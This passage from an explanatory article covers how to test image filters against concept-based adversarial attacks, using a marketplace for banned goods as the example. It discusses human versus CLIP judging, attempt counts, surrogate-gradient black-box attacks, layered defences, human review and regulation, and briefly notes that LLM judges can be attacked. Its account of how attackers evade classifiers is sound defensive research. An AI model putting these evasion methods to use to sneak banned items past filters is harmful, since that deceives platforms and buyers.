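5. Report the success rate, the attempts per success, and the error rate on ordinary pictures.

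Testing a classifier on new objects is as important as testing it on new kinds of attack. Zhang and colleagues used only 26 objects, and left out four others from the same collection partly because they were hard to generate from text. Pictures of the same object probably tend to succeed or fail together, so if a defender trained on 20 of the 26 objects and tested on the rest, the result would be evidence about only six objects, however many pictures the test used.

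### Who decides what the image shows

Automatic measures are a poor replacement for human labels. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to compare each adversarial image with its original. The table shows these scores beside the votes of the five people in their user study.

| Attack on the standard ResNet-50 | CLIP similarity | Same item, according to people |
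|---|---|---|
| NCF (recolouring) | 0.873 | 18.6% |
| Single-image version | 0.858 | 80.4% |
| Concept-based, conservative | 0.828 | 96.5% |
| DiffAttack | 0.809 | 75.8% |
| Concept-based, aggressive | 0.804 | 88.1% |
| ACA | 0.786 | 28.1% |

The attack with the highest CLIP score scored lowest with the human judges. CLIP compares whole pictures, so a new background probably lowers the score, but the judges could ignore the background. The judges were also told to answer "no" if a clear difference in colour affected recognition, which counted against a recolouring attack.

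The question put to human judges therefore has to match the threat model too. A marketplace that bans knives, for example, would want judges to count a recoloured knife as a knife, so it should ask trained reviewers whether the picture shows a banned item, without showing them the original.

Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that as research on adversarial attacks moves from image classifiers to large language models, its problems are becoming harder to define, solve and evaluate. A norm-bounded test of a classifier has a clear goal, a fixed limit on the attacker and a simple measure of success. Tests of language models usually have no limit on the input, and someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but it is less reliable than a person and may itself be open to attack. A defence that resembles the judge can also score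 almost perfectly while failing on every case the judge misses.

Concept-based attacks bring some of these difficulties back to image classifiers, because there is no longer a distance limit and the tester needs people to confirm each label. If a platform used CLIP both to filter pictures and to judge the test, the filter and the judge would make the same mistakes. But the image problem is still better defined, because people can usually agree on whether a picture shows a corgi.

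Rando and colleagues recommend that research aimed at scientific understanding focus on formal, well-defined sub-problems. For concept-based attacks, that could mean a public test that fixes the objects, the generator and the number of attempts, so that results can be compared between defences. A good score would not show that a marketplace filter is safe, since real sellers can use other generators and keep trying.

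### Counting the attempts

A success rate depends partly on how often the attacker may try. Zhang and colleagues ran their attack on the standard ResNet-50 with one, five and ten candidate images per attack. Dividing the number of images generated by the number of successful attacks gives the images per success:

| Candidates per attack | Single-image success | Images per success | Concept-based success | Images per success |
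|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 3.8 | 81.4% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 50.4% | 9.9 | 96.3% | 5.2 |
| 10 | 59.2% | 16.9 | 97.8% | 10.2 |

The single-image attack's success rate more than doubled against the same classifier when it used ten candidates instead of one. An attacker who stopped at the first success would need fewer images than the lower rows suggest. Even so, a test with one candidate can make a defence look much stronger than it is. If a defence cut the success rate of a single attempt to 10%, at least one of ten independent attempts would still succeed 65% of the time.

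Attempts are only part of the attacker's effort, since the attacker must also prepare a model of each object. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found that human work counts too. They examined a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector in as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

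Research rarely measures such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human work.

### Limiting access to the classifier

The concept-based attack has a high white-box success rate but rarely transfers to other models, which is a reason to keep a filter's weights secret. Transfer also depends on which substitute model the attacker uses. Images that Zhang and colleagues made against ResNet-50 Adv transferred to the other three defended classifiers about twice as often as images made against the standard network, though still less than 3% of the time.

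Secrecy protects less than these rates for targeted attacks suggest, because the marketplace seller only needs the classifier to give any wrong label. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that attacks designed to transfer between models do considerably better than theirs.

An attacker who can query the system can also combine its answers with the gradients of a substitute network. In *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, Lord and colleagues (2022) used the gradients to choose promising changes to an image and the target's answers to decide which to keep. With a ResNet-152 as the substitute, their untargeted attack fooled a VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, 99.9% of the time, with a median of six queries. This shows that hidden weights alone may protect a classifier very little. The result does not show how many queries a concept-based attack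 would need, because the VGG-16 was undefended and the attack made small changes to existing photographs.

Lord and colleagues' attack needs the target's class scores. A marketplace does not need to publish these scores and can return only "accepted" or "rejected". Some attacks use only the final label, such as the one Schott and colleagues used on digits, but each answer gives the attacker less information.

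If six queries can be enough, a limit of ten uploads a day is a weak defence. The platform can instead penalise failed attempts, because a rejected picture of a banned item is evidence against the account that uploaded it. Suppose each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing. If the platform suspends an account after its first rejection, the seller has a 10% chance of getting a picture through. If it waits for the third, the chance rises to 27%. The platform also has to link accounts run by the same person, and to give honest users a way to appeal, since the filter will wrongly reject some of their pictures.

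Monitoring also has a limit. Because a learned model always makes some errors, a defender can hardly tell an attack from a new but genuine kind of input (*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, 2020). For example, a sudden run of unusual animal pictures might come from an attacker or from a local pet show.

Secrecy can also hide weaknesses from the defender. Rando and colleagues warn that complex and opaque systems prevent rigorous, reproducible tests. A platform can reduce this problem by giving the weights to independent testers while withholding them from the public.

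### Using models with different errors

Low transfer suggests that a second classifier would catch many of the pictures that fool the first. But Lord and colleagues based their attack on the assumption that networks trained for the same task learn similar functions, and the attack's success supports that assumption. A second network trained on the same data may therefore add little protection. One trained on different data, or one that reads the listing's text, is more likely to make different errors. The tester should attack the models together and report how many pictures get past all of them, because this number can't be calculated from each model's separate results.

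Facebook's spam detection has several such layers. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, whose team included a Meta employee, the first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. Every layer mixes machine learning with other techniques. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system combines the results of several layers and delays its response, so an attacker may not learn which layer stopped an attempt, or even that machine learning was involved. The team reports that only a small portion of malicious actions get through, and only with great effort, but their summary gives no rate.

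### Human review

Human reviewers are a good safeguard against the marketplace attack because the seller needs buyers to recognise the item. If a buyer can see that a picture shows a banned gun, a reviewer can too. The difficulty is deciding which pictures to review.

A common method is to have experts review the cases in which the model is uncertain. A security company that worked with Apruzzese and colleagues does this with a phishing detector based on deep learning. In July 2022 alone, experts had to check about 9,000 samples by hand. An image filter could use the same method, but the reviewers would never see a picture that the classifier confidently mislabels.

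Random checks avoid that problem but find few attacks. If a million uploads include 100 attacks, reviewing a random 1% means looking at 10,000 pictures to find one attack on average. Choosing pictures by risk is more efficient. Suppose that new accounts and sensitive categories make up 2% of uploads but contain half of the attacks. Reviewing all 20,000, at 20 seconds each, would take about 111 hours and could find 50 attacks.

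Reviewers may recognise a banned item without realising that someone attacked the filter. Schneider and Apruzzese argue that people quickly suspect an attack when a classifier gets an obvious picture wrong for no visible reason, but are more likely to blame the classifier when the picture is somewhat confusing. It is also harder to prove that someone made such a picture to deceive. Misclassifying a corgi in an odd pose, for example, could easily pass for an ordinary mistake. A platform should therefore look for repeated errors involving the same item or account, even if each one seems innocent.

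### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that they could trace to adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They also analysed the samples for which the phishing detector's output was uncertain. Most were unlike anything in its training data, but a smaller group used techniques that attackers had known for decades. The researchers released screenshots of 100 such evasive pages with *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

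This is useful evidence about phishing, but it cannot rule out more advanced attacks. The samples came from cases in which the detector was uncertain, so they would not have included an attack that made it confidently wrong. A successful attack may also leave no sign of how it was made. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients "but we cannot prove it (yet)". Their study also predates the concept-based attack of Zhang and colleagues.

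*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion after examining supposedly real attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some would not have achieved what a realistic attacker wants. In others, academics had attacked real or realistic systems without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no concrete evidence exists of attackers using gradients to avoid network intrusion detection, so it is not independent confirmation.

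Attackers make large, meaningful changes by hand. Gilmer and colleagues report that people who illegally stream copyrighted video crop it or film a television screen to avoid automatic detection. Designers should therefore test a filter against simple manual changes and unusual photographs before putting much effort into generated images.

Generative attacks may become more common as they get easier to use. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that building a tool to produce varied attacks with no obvious feature in common takes more effort than the optimisation. Zhang and colleagues have published their code, which removes some of that work, although an attacker would still have to adapt it to a system whose gradients are secret.

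### Official guidance and law

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), is voluntary guidance that classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It names adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the main defences that have held up against adversarial examples. It covers physical attacks, such as stickers on road signs, as well as invisible changes. But it defines an adversarial example as a modified sample, which does not clearly include a new picture made from scratch.

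Article 15 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This wording covers both generated pictures and small perturbations, but the article does not distinguish between them or set a test for either.

The requirement does not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Filtering banned goods is not a listed use, so Article 15 would probably not apply to the marketplace even then.

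ETSI, a European standards organisation, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in 2025 as the specification TS 104 223, and has since made it a European Standard, EN 304 223. It requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, test them before release and monitor them in use. It also gives query rate limits as an example of how to protect a model that outsiders can reach. These requirements are broad enough to cover concept-based images, but the standard has no separate test for them. The NIST taxonomy, Article 15 and the ETSI standard do not specify whether testing only changes of up to 8/255 is enough.
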